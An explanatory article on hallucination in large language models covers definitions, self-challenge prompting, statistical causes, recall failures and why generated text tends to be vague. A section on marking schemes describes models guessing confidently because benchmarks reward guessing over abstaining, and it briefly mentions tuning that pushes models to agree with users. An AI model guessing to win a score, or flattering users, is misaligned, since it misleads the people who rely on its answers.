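# Hallucination in large language models, and whether having a model challenge its own output reduces it

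## What hallucination and self-challenge prompting are

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Most of what they write is fluent and much of it is accurate, but some of it is false or unsupported. Researchers call such statements hallucinations. Models also write sentences that are true but nearly empty and would fit other subjects equally well. Self-challenge prompting is a family of methods that aim to reduce both faults without retraining the model. A user, or a program acting for the user, asks the model to criticise, question or argue against its own draft, and then to revise it.

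The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, lists fabricated information among the failures of current systems. The experts judge that existing techniques lower failure rates, but not enough for many high-stakes uses.

### How a language model writes

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The council voted to close the", a good model gives "library" and "school" a reasonable probability and "triangle" almost none. The software around the model picks one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Generating an essay takes a thousand or more repetitions of this step.

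The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that developers set by training. First, an algorithm runs the model over an enormous collection of text and adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Developers then tune the model on human preferences. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and further training adjusts the language model's weights to favour answers that the second model scores highly. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) points out that factual accuracy is not the direct goal of token prediction. Predicted text is accurate only to the extent that likely text is also true.

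Developers have trained some newer systems, called reasoning models, to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, often including checks on their own work. This makes self-challenge harder to study, because such a model may have already criticised its draft before anyone asks it to.

A prompt is the text that a person or program gives a model. It can include a question, instructions, documents and earlier parts of a conversation. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone with access to a model can try it.

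### Hallucination, faithfulness and factuality

A hallucination is a statement in a model's output that is false, or that neither the given source nor the known facts support. The definition covers two kinds of failure, which can occur separately, as a real summary shows. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) compares several systems' summaries of a news article about Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative member of parliament who had just won his party's nomination for mayor of London. One system, an early GPT model, wrote of "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin's bid to become Labour's candidate" in the 2016 election. No such MP exists, and Labour was the opposing party. The election did take place in 2016, but that year appears nowhere in the article, where the journalist wrote only that the sitting mayor would step down "next year".

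An output is faithful if it agrees with the source text in the prompt, and factual if it agrees with real-world facts. "Goldwin" is neither, while "2016" is factual but unfaithful.

Suppose a user asks for a biography of a local councillor and supplies no documents. The model writes that she holds a law degree from Leeds, but she never went to university. This is an error of factuality only, because there is no source for the biography to be faithful to. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still sorts hallucinations by factuality and faithfulness.

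Researchers disagree about cases like "2016". On the definition above, it is unfaithful to the document but not a hallucination, because the known facts support it. Maynez and colleagues count every span that the document does not support as a hallucination, but accept the true ones if they improve the summary. In their data, human annotators found that over 90% of the additions from outside the article were wrong. The systems of 2020 were far weaker than today's, so the figure is out of date, but a reader still cannot tell a true addition from a false one by looking at it.

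*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the history of this disagreement. In early work on machine translation, "hallucination" meant a translation unrelated to the source. Researchers on summarisation narrowed it to spans of text that the source didn't support. Once models began answering questions without a source, it came to mean factual error in general. These definitions can conflict. For example, a model might be given a passage which states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, then be asked where Holmes lives. If it replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, a summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination, while a researcher on general question answering might call it correct.

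Liu and colleagues propose that evaluators first state what counts as the truth, what part of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Evaluators then split the output into individual claims and mark each true, false or unknown. The output counts as a hallucination if any claim is false. If the article is the only source of truth, "Goldwin" and "Labour's candidate" are false and "2016" is presumably unknown, which Liu and colleagues do not automatically treat as a hallucination. Three reasonable definitions therefore give different verdicts on the same date, and a report that some method "reduces hallucinations by 40%" means little unless readers know which definition it uses.

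Researchers also disagree about whether an error must be confident to count as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. They argue that a model which answers "I don't know" has not hallucinated. Of the 24 authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish such answers from hallucinations, and 4 said they had done so in their own work. Declining to answer, or admitting not to know, is called abstention. It matters for self-challenge because a revision that replaces the councillor's law degree with "her education is not known" removes a hallucination, but a test that marks every answer except the right one as wrong will show no gain.

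### Non-specific content

Non-specific content is text that may be true but would fit almost any input, so it tells the reader little about the one at hand. For example, the summary of the Goldsmith article could have ended with "The outcome could have a significant impact on many people." A fact-checker would let that sentence pass, but it would also fit a story about a strike, a drug trial or a football merger.

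In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues at Google asked human judges whether each chatbot reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice", as a reply to "I love tennis", makes sense but is not specific. To show that the first test alone rewards vague replies, they built a trivial bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Judges rated none of its replies as specific, but they found that 70% made sense, compared with 62% for a real chatbot of the time.

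Other researchers have turned the idea into a scale. For *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (2026), a model rated feedback on Estonian essays from 1, for comments that could fit almost any essay, to 5, for comments that would not fit many others without major changes. The researchers instructed the model to ignore correctness so that it scored specificity separately. *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (2023) describes a test that doesn't use ratings. The researchers measured how much a model's comments on a paper overlapped with those of human reviewers, then swapped in the model's comments on a different paper. If the comments are generic, the swap should make little difference to the overlap.

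### The self-challenge loop

In self-challenge prompting, the model first writes a draft. In the challenge step, it receives the draft back with an instruction to find faults. In the revision step, it rewrites the draft to address the objections. The loop can then repeat with the new version until a stopping rule ends it.

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, set this out as an algorithm in which a single model plays every part. Write M for the model, x for the task, y for a draft, c for a challenge, p for the instruction at each step and t for the number of rounds so far:

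```
draft:      y(0)   = M(p_draft, x)
challenge:  c(t)   = M(p_challenge, x, y(t))
revision:   y(t+1) = M(p_revise, x, y(0), c(0), ..., y(t), c(t))
```

The last line keeps all earlier drafts and criticisms in the prompt so that the model is less likely to repeat a mistake, and its weights stay the same throughout.

The Goldsmith summary can serve as an example. The first prompt is "Summarise the article below in two sentences", followed by the article. The draft is the early GPT model's summary, tidied into a full sentence, followed by the vague sentence: "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin is bidding to become Labour's candidate in the 2016 London mayoral election. The outcome could have a significant impact on many people."

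The challenge prompt contains the article, the draft and this instruction: "Assume that the summary contains mistakes. List every detail that the article does not support. Then list every sentence that would fit other articles equally well. If you find neither, reply NO PROBLEMS." If the prompt works, the model returns four objections: the man's name is Goldsmith; he stood for the Conservatives, and Labour's Sadiq Khan is his likely rival; the article gives no year for the election; and the second sentence would fit any election.

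The revision prompt is "Rewrite the summary to remove the problems listed. Add nothing that the article does not contain." A good result would be: "Conservative MP Zac Goldsmith has won his party's nomination for mayor of London with 70% of the 9,227 votes cast. He is likely to face Labour's Sadiq Khan." The model then gets the challenge prompt again with the new version, and the loop ends when it replies NO PROBLEMS.

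This example shows the loop at its best, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that result. The model could overlook "Goldwin" in the challenge just as it did in the draft. Even here, the revision lost a true and useful date. Keeping it would require a different challenge prompt that tests statements for factuality instead of faithfulness.

Methods differ in how they decide when to stop revising. Madaan and colleagues let the model signal that it had finished, with a limit of four rounds. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) treats stopping as a decision theory problem, in which the number of rounds depends on the expected improvement from another round and the computation it requires. In that work, though, outside checkers score each version, which makes the improvement easier to estimate.

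### Forms of the challenge

The challenge can be a request for a score. The prompt might be "Rate this summary from 1 to 10 for factual support and for specificity", and the model revises the summary whenever either score falls below a threshold. *ChallengeMe* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this method in a summarising framework designed to correct two faults, hallucination and lack of specificity.

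A score of 4 indicates that something is wrong but not where. Checking questions are more specific, such as "What is the candidate's surname?", "Which party chose him?" and "In what year is the election?" The model answers each one, and any answer that doesn't match the draft shows where to revise. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) cites Chain-of-Verification, a 2023 method, as the version that replaces open-ended criticism with a structured set of such questions.

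A user can also ask the model to argue against its own output, with a prompt such as "Make the strongest argument that this summary misleads its readers." In a method researchers call debate, several copies of a model can criticise one another's answers.

A challenge can be worded as if the answer contains mistakes, as in the Goldsmith example. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, used a more neutral prompt. They told the model that the answer might be right or wrong, then asked it to "report any serious problems you find". Some experimenters skip the separate challenge. For logic puzzles and word games, Stav and colleagues asked the model to reread the question and its answer and then revise the answer. For harder, open-ended questions, they had it write a critique first.

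Prompts that have a model challenge its own draft are often called adversarial. Elsewhere in computer science, the word usually refers to an attacker who tries to fool a model. Cossio gives the example of a prompt planted with invented details, which the model then elaborates as if they were true. Deng and colleagues were inspired by generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and a second tries to tell them from real ones. Training changes those networks, whereas a generator and an inspector made from prompts stay fixed.

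### Where the criticism comes from

In the Goldsmith example the model had the article, its own draft and nothing else. Huang and colleagues call this setting intrinsic self-correction: the model revises by its own judgement alone, without search, tools, tests or the right answer. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) describes it as a standard pattern by now. (The name has no connection with "intrinsic hallucination", a common label for statements that contradict the source.)

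The alternative is external feedback, which is information from outside the model. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) lists sources including program runs, proof checkers, search engines, Wikipedia, human comments, stronger models and known correct answers. Results from one setting do not carry over to the other. Huang and colleagues found that the gains in some earlier papers came from experimenters using the correct answers to decide when to stop the loop. The gains vanished when those answers were removed.

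Intrinsic self-correction is also harder in some tasks than in others. The model can catch "Goldwin" by comparing two pieces of text in its prompt, but to catch the councillor's law degree it can rely only on the weights that produced that claim. Kim and colleagues propose testing whether the model can recover the right answer from its weights by asking the same question in about ten different wordings. If none of them produces the right answer, the model probably needs information from outside. Across the methods they re-tested, correction worked far better on errors where at least one wording did produce it.

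Self-challenge prompting is worth using if it removes more unsupported statements than it adds on drafts whose errors are less glaring than "Goldwin", and if this benefit outweighs the drawbacks. One drawback is the extra computing. Huang and colleagues counted one run of the model for a plain answer, three after one round of challenge and revision, and five after two. The other drawbacks are harder to count, because a revision can delete a true detail, as happened to "2016", or replace a right answer with a wrong one.

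## Why models state things that nothing supports

How much a model can correct by challenging its own output depends on what caused the error. The training text may not have included where the councillor studied, or it may have, and the draft was wrong for another reason. Researchers have proposed many causes, with support ranging from mathematical proof to a few striking examples.

### Facts that follow no pattern

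Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different date in each of three attempts, and none was in the right season. They trace such errors to pretraining, the first stage of training, and argue that the errors would appear even if every sentence in the training text were true.

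Their argument links writing statements to judging them. Take a set of plausible statements and divide it into valid ones, V, and errors, E. The training text contains only valid statements. Write err for the probability that the trained model generates an error. Now set a test of judgement in which half the items come from the training text and half are errors picked at random. The model can serve as the judge: a statement passes as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Write err_iiv for the share of items this judge gets wrong (the letters stand for "Is-It-Valid"). Then:

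```
err  ≥  2 · err_iiv  −  |V|/|E|  −  δ
```

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. δ is the gap between how often the model generates statements above the 1/|E| threshold and how often those statements occur in the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because, when the gap is large, scaling those statements' probabilities up or down would make the model fit the text better.

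The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately. If the judge wrongly accepts an error, that error has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. The judge may also wrongly reject valid statements because the model gives each of them a low probability. If these make up a fifth of the training text, about a fifth of a calibrated model's output must also be low-probability statements. Few of those statements can be valid, because there are only |V| valid statements and the model generates each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors.

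The bound can be calculated for a single birthday, which has one valid date and 364 wrong ones. A model that has learned only that the answer is a date gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects all of them, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. With err_iiv at 1/2 and δ at zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A random guess is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

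Kalai and colleagues count the facts that appear exactly once in the training text. They use this count to estimate how often a model will need a birthday that the text never gave, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a fifth of the birthday mentions in the text are one-offs, such as a date in a single obituary. Then about a fifth of any further mentions would concern people whose birthdays the text never gave. A calibrated model reproduces that mixture, so about a fifth of the birthdays it states will be guesses. The one-offs are used only to estimate the share of missing birthdays, and the model may reproduce many of the one-offs correctly.

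Write sr for the share of one-offs (the "singleton rate") and N for the number of training examples. For arbitrary facts of this kind, with a probability of at least 99%:

```
err  ≥  sr  −  2/|E|  −  (35 + 6 ln N)/√N  −  δ
```

Because of the correction terms, the guaranteed minimum error rate can be well below the one in the usual summary, "20% one-offs means at least 20% hallucinations". With perfect calibration and a singleton rate of 20%, the minimum is about 18% for a hundred million examples and less than 8% for one million. The capitals of countries appear over and over, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the bound sets no minimum above zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

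The idea began with *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). Its result had the same form (the share of facts seen once, minus miscalibration, minus small terms) but left out prompts and the option of abstaining. The paper's example was a post about somebody eating a tuna sandwich at a named café last Tuesday. No rule lets a reader work out whether such a post is true, and if half of all such posts appear only once, a calibrated model will invent about half of those it writes. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) concludes from this that simple counts in the training data can predict a hallucination rate, provided that the model is well calibrated.

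In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship by training simple models, small enough to control, on 10,000 film records. Each record listed an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and the researchers varied how many records appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false records rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Deliberately miscalibrating models by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut hallucination by up to 40%. The effect was statistically significant in six of eight set-ups, some of which used language models fine-tuned on short biographies. The results support the direction of the effect the theory predicts but not its exact size, since the coefficients varied widely between models. Kalai and Vempala themselves reviewed the paper for the journal.

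The singleton rate does not explain every error. Authors publicise their books and articles, so most titles appear in many places and their singleton rate should be low, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to poor models, meaning models that represent a subject badly even when the data are plentiful. A clearer example is letter counting. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, because it processes the word as a few tokens and not as letters. The related reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted one. Models also repeat falsehoods that were common in their training text, such as popular misconceptions.

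### Marking schemes that reward guessing

Developers tune pretrained models before release, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that many false statements remain because of the tests developers use to compare models. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than abstaining. A model that guesses 1,000 unknown birthdays will score about three points, compared with zero if it abstains. A vague answer such as "sometime in autumn" would also earn nothing, so this scoring encourages specific errors rather than vague answers.

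In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. They also ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered almost every question, getting 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, even though it made nearly four times as many errors.

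They propose charging for wrong answers and stating the charge in the question. Choose a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is:

```
p  −  (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)
```

The average score from answering is positive only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than t, the confidence threshold. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer loses 3 points, so an answer with a 90% chance of being right scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points on average. An answer with a 60% chance scores 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. Setting t to zero removes the penalty, as in ordinary marking. Even a mild penalty of one point per error reverses the order of the two OpenAI models, with o4-mini scoring −56.2 points per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scoring −4.8.

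Telling models how errors are penalized changes how they answer. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that errors carried no penalty, it declined only 1.5% of the questions. Its accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points and its error rate by 55.9, so roughly nine in ten of the additional answers were wrong.

They then tried a safeguard on four of the strongest models of the time. Each model answered every question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. On Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%. On xAI's Grok 4, wrong answers fell from about 47% to 15% and right answers from 49% to 36%. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models. When the questions stated a one-point penalty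 for wrong answers, the safeguard raised all four models' scores.

This evidence shows that common tests reward guessing and that models guess, but not how much of the guessing comes from the tests, because Kalai and colleagues did not train otherwise identical models under different marking schemes. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language companion piece, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Incentives are only part of the problem. Even when the questions stated penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models answered so often that they scored below zero, which is worse than if they had refused every question. Tuning on human preferences can also push a model towards agreeing with its user, which *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) treats as another source of falsehood.

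### Objections to the statistical account

Cossio sets out a proof by Xu and colleagues that every computable language model must hallucinate, whatever its design or training. The proof takes each successive state of a model during training, picks a question, and defines the correct answer to be different from the one the model gives in that state. One corollary is that no model can eliminate hallucination by its own means, which would seem to show that having a model challenge its own output doesn't work.

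Kalai and colleagues reply that a model that never hallucinates is easy to build. It could use a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and output "I don't know" to everything else. Both results can hold because they define hallucination differently. In Xu's proof, each question has exactly one correct output and any other output is a hallucination, which normally includes "I don't know". The proof also shows only that some errors must exist, not how often they would occur on questions people ask, so it doesn't show that self-challenge is useless.

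Another objection is that the pretraining bound doesn't apply to the chatbots people use. The bound covers only calibrated models, and further tuning usually damages calibration, as OpenAI found when it measured GPT-4. Kalai and colleagues accept this. They argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but not tuned further. In their view, a well-tuned model should be badly calibrated in this sense because it withholds guesses that the training text would have contained.

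Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination. Their result depends on how much probability a model gives to statements absent from its training data, which they call innovation. A model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, calibrated or not, and more training data alone will not prevent it. A model can avoid this only by repeating what it has seen. But the proof assumes, as Kalai and Vempala's framework does, that given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, and that true statements are rare. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model that has learned the rules can produce true sums that appear nowhere in its training text.

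OpenAI argues that search engines and better models will not make the problem disappear. It says accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no findable answer, and ordinary marking still favors guessing over abstaining when a search fails. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the proposed remedy, which is that people seldom state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could learn to abstain when a test announces a penalty for wrong answers and keep guessing everywhere else.

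### Facts the model can recall but does not use

The birthday argument concerns missing knowledge, but models also get things wrong when they have the relevant facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, built a test to separate these two kinds of error. They picked pairs of very similar scientists from Wikipedia profiles, then had a model write a description that fitted both, plus one fact that ruled out one of them. For example, a question might describe a physicist and university teacher who did not formulate special relativity, and ask whether this is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. The answer must be Fermi, but a model may still pick Einstein because "special relativity" and "Einstein" occur together so often.

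The test has 2,925 such questions. Each comes with two factual questions, one about each scientist, that test whether the model can recall the decisive facts in isolation. In another version, the prompt also supplies both scientists' profiles. Hu and colleagues switched off web search throughout and ran each model at two levels of reasoning effort.

| Model and setting | Wrong, names only | Wrong, profiles supplied | Share of names-only errors made despite recalling both facts |
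|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 0.2% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 0% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low | 2.5% | 0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high | 3.1% | 0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 0% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 0% | 53.0% |

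In most settings, the model had answered both factual questions correctly in more than half of the cases where it made an error. Cases where it had failed both made up at most 5.5% of errors. A model can answer a short factual question by luck, so the last column probably overstates slightly how often the model knew both facts, but luck is unlikely to explain most of these cases. Gemini's low error rates need more caution because Hu and colleagues used Gemini to write the questions.

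They attribute the pattern to competition between associations learned in training. In their mathematical model, the odds of the wrong answer over the right one depend on how often each association occurred in training, so a common association can produce a wrong answer even when the prompt supports a rarer, correct one. This follows from assuming that the prompt's wording doesn't change the relative odds of the two answers, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. They add that strong enough evidence in the prompt can still make the right answer more likely than the wrong one. They could not count the associations because they had no access to the companies' training data.

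A cruder version of this explanation, that models simply prefer famous names, failed when tested. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.3% of the questions, but every model did better on those questions than on the rest. Claude at low effort got 17.4% of them wrong, compared with 34.2% of the others. If models do use a shortcut, it must depend on particular associations, such as between a person and a prize, rather than on fame in general.

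### Signals that a name is familiar

A model could avoid many false statements if it had an internal signal for when it lacked information about a person. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found signals of roughly this kind using sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into many separate features. Some features became active for athletes or films the model could recall facts about, and others for names it didn't recognise. Changing these features in one direction made the model refuse questions about people it had information about, while changing them in the other made it invent details about unknown people it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

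The researchers found the features in a base model, but altering them also changed when the chat version refused to answer. This suggests that tuning a model to decline questions builds on a familiarity signal already present after pretraining.

Researchers at Anthropic reported something similar in Claude. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude declines unfamiliar questions by default, and circuits for "known entities" switch this default off. Claude declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person, but began to hallucinate when the researchers added signals of familiarity.

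These experiments show that the signal can cause refusal or invention, but not how many everyday hallucinations come from it misfiring. It could plausibly misfire when a name appeared often enough in the training data to seem familiar, but the fact in question never appeared. Adam Kalai's birthday may be such a case, since he is a researcher whose papers are widely available.

The signal is also of little use to readers who cannot see it. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. It also points out that this calibration is a property of the models' internal probabilities, which users see only if something puts them into words.

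### Summaries that depart from their source

None of the statistical arguments explains why a model would get a summary wrong. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for such errors, because anyone with the source can check the summary against it and discard the summary if it is wrong. Models still make these errors. Cossio gives the example of a summary claiming that the FDA rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article reports that the FDA approved it in 2019.

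A likely cause is that associations from training override the text in the prompt. This is presumably why the Goldsmith summary includes "2016", and "Labour's candidate" may have arisen the same way, though a single output can't show this. Cossio also lists faulty training data as a cause. A model learns to add details if its example summaries contain details that their articles lack.

Some of Hu and colleagues' results are relevant to summaries, although they did not test them. When they supplied the scientists' profiles, the models made almost no errors, so these models usually followed a text that stated the answer. They did worse on a second test, which consisted of 500 everyday choices. In one question, an inspector is waiting at a test pad to check a trailer's brakes, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer there or walk over without it. Some models advised walking. The prompts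 contained all the necessary information, but Gemini chose wrongly on 3.6% of the questions, GPT on 8.8%, Claude on 16.2% and DeepSeek, without reasoning, on 36.4%. This may be because a profile states the deciding fact, whereas the trailer question requires the model to infer that the trailer must be there for the brake test. If so, errors in summaries are most likely where the article implies something without stating it.

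### Which errors a second look can reach

Departures from a source should be the easiest errors for a model to repair in its own output, because the source is still in the prompt during the challenge. The model must still detect the mismatch, and its ability to find its own errors has to be measured.

A challenge can also correct errors where the model failed to use facts it can recall, if the challenge asks for those facts separately. In the scientist test, Claude at low effort could supply both decisive facts for 60.7% of the questions it got wrong. Hu and colleagues suggest checking a final answer against facts elicited one at a time, but they did not test this. Extra reasoning, which often includes rechecking the answer, cut Claude's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2% but did not lower Gemini's. Challenges can correct letter-counting errors too, but the second attempt has to use a different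 procedure, such as spelling the word out, because DeepSeek-V3 repeated its mistake when asked the same question again.

If a birthday never appeared in training, a model cannot find the right date by criticizing its own answer. Asking "Is this date right?" is the Is-It-Valid test from the pretraining argument, and for such a fact the model can do no better than chance. It may still be able to tell that it is guessing, and then the best revision it can make is "I don't know". If its guesses were spread evenly over the year, two independent ones would agree only once in 365 times, which is why comparing two answers removed so many errors from Gemini and Grok. A prompt that states a penalty for errors can have a similar effect.

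Errors caused by misplaced familiarity are harder for a model to catch by challenging its own output. The signal that allowed the model to invent details about a name in the draft is likely to be active again during the challenge, because the name and the weights are the same. None of these studies tested that directly. Widely repeated falsehoods are probably the worst case. A model trained on thousands of pages that repeat a misconception will tend to give the same wrong answer each time, with high confidence, and will accept it again on review. Comparing independent answers doesn't help, because they agree. Correcting this kind of error takes external feedback, such as a retrieved document that contradicts it.

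## Why generated text is vague, and how detail trades against accuracy

When a model cannot recall where a councillor studied, it can invent a law degree or state that it lacks the information. It can also write that she "brings a wealth of experience to the role", which is hard to disprove and tells the reader almost nothing. A good challenge to the model's output should catch such a sentence. But revision can also make the text vaguer, because removing details is an easy way to remove errors.

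### Why likely text is generic

Pretraining is one cause of vagueness, because it favours likely text and stock phrases are likely in many documents. A model with little information about a councillor will give "a wealth of experience", which fits thousands of biographies, a higher probability than "chaired the drainage committee", which fits very few.

Tuning on human preferences seems to strengthen the effect. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who compare answers favour familiar wording even when it is no more correct, a tendency they call typicality bias. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately. The two answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The researchers then fitted this equation to the helpfulness ratings:

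```
r(x, y)  =  r_true(x, y)  +  α · log π_ref(y | x)  +  ε
```

Here r is the rating of answer y to prompt x, r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π_ref(y | x) is the probability an untuned model assigns to the answer, and ε is noise. If familiarity made no difference to raters, α would be zero. The measured value was 0.57 with one untuned model and 0.65 with another.

Even a modest bias can have a large effect after tuning. The usual method maximises the predicted rating, minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the untuned model. Among answers that are equally useful, the tuned model's probabilities are then proportional to:

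```
π_ref(y | x)^γ,   where γ = 1 + α/β
```

Because α is positive, γ is greater than 1. This shifts probability from less likely answers to more likely ones. Suppose the untuned model gives one opening sentence a probability of 60% and an equally good one 40%. With γ at 3, the probabilities become 77% and 23%, and with γ at 10, they become 98% and 2%.

Vague statements are also safer. If "born in London" is true, so is "born in England", so the broader claim is always at least as probable. A vague answer earns nothing on the short-answer tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, but vagueness helps in long answers, which people usually check for false statements. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), two annotators rated the level of detail in biographies of 100 subjects. They found that biographies from models trained to be more factual were vaguer overall than those from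 the baseline.

### How alike the answers are

Researchers have mostly studied this pull towards the typical by measuring how similar answers to one prompt are. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 models answer 100 open-ended queries from real conversations, 50 times each. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar content. In 79% of cases the average similarity among one model's 50 answers to a query was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two models produced the same one, word for word: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." (Both were Qwen models from one company, which makes the coincidence less striking.)

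These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different answers to the same question normally are. Jiang and colleagues gave a reference value of 0.1 to 0.2, but it comes from randomly paired answers, and they acknowledge that it is not a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8 even when the two answers to the same prompt expressed different ideas. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but neither team collected human answers for comparison.

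In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) compared models' answers without using embeddings. He asked 105 models to name one example from each of 95 categories, such as a tree or a tool, and also to "pick a word", eight times per prompt. Oak made up 95% of the trees, and "serendipity" made up 46% of the words picked. In the 20 categories for which psychologists had already recorded people's first answers, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' replies and 36% of the people's. The people were American undergraduates of around 2004, and a broader sample would probably have varied more. A companion study, *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026), found that the share of "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64% when the prompt requested JSON, a data format that software reads.

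The census is also evidence that typicality bias, raters' taste for the familiar, doesn't fully explain why models' answers narrow. OLMo 3.1 32B is an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Before any tuning, 23% of its answers matched the most common answer across the 105 models. This rose to 54% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, but only to 58% after preference tuning. Part of the first jump comes from the model learning to answer questions at all, and one-word answers are a narrow test. Narrowing is also not inevitable, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that answers can vary more than the target data, depending on the model and dataset.

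None of these studies measures non-specific content directly, because an answer like "oak" is specific however often models give it. The feedback study described earlier comes closer by swapping a model's comments on one research paper for its comments on another.

A challenge such as "be less generic" may not help much. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 different fruits instead of 4, but 44% of the answers were durian and the top three fruits accounted for 84%. The models had switched to the standard unusual answer. Reasoning doesn't obviously help either. Of 25 models that can run with or without it, 22 gave more conventional answers with reasoning on.

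Zhang and colleagues recommend asking for several answers with a probability for each, which raised diversity in creative writing to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of a direct request. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this did about as well as asking for many answers without probabilities, or slightly worse, so most of the gain probably comes from asking for several answers.

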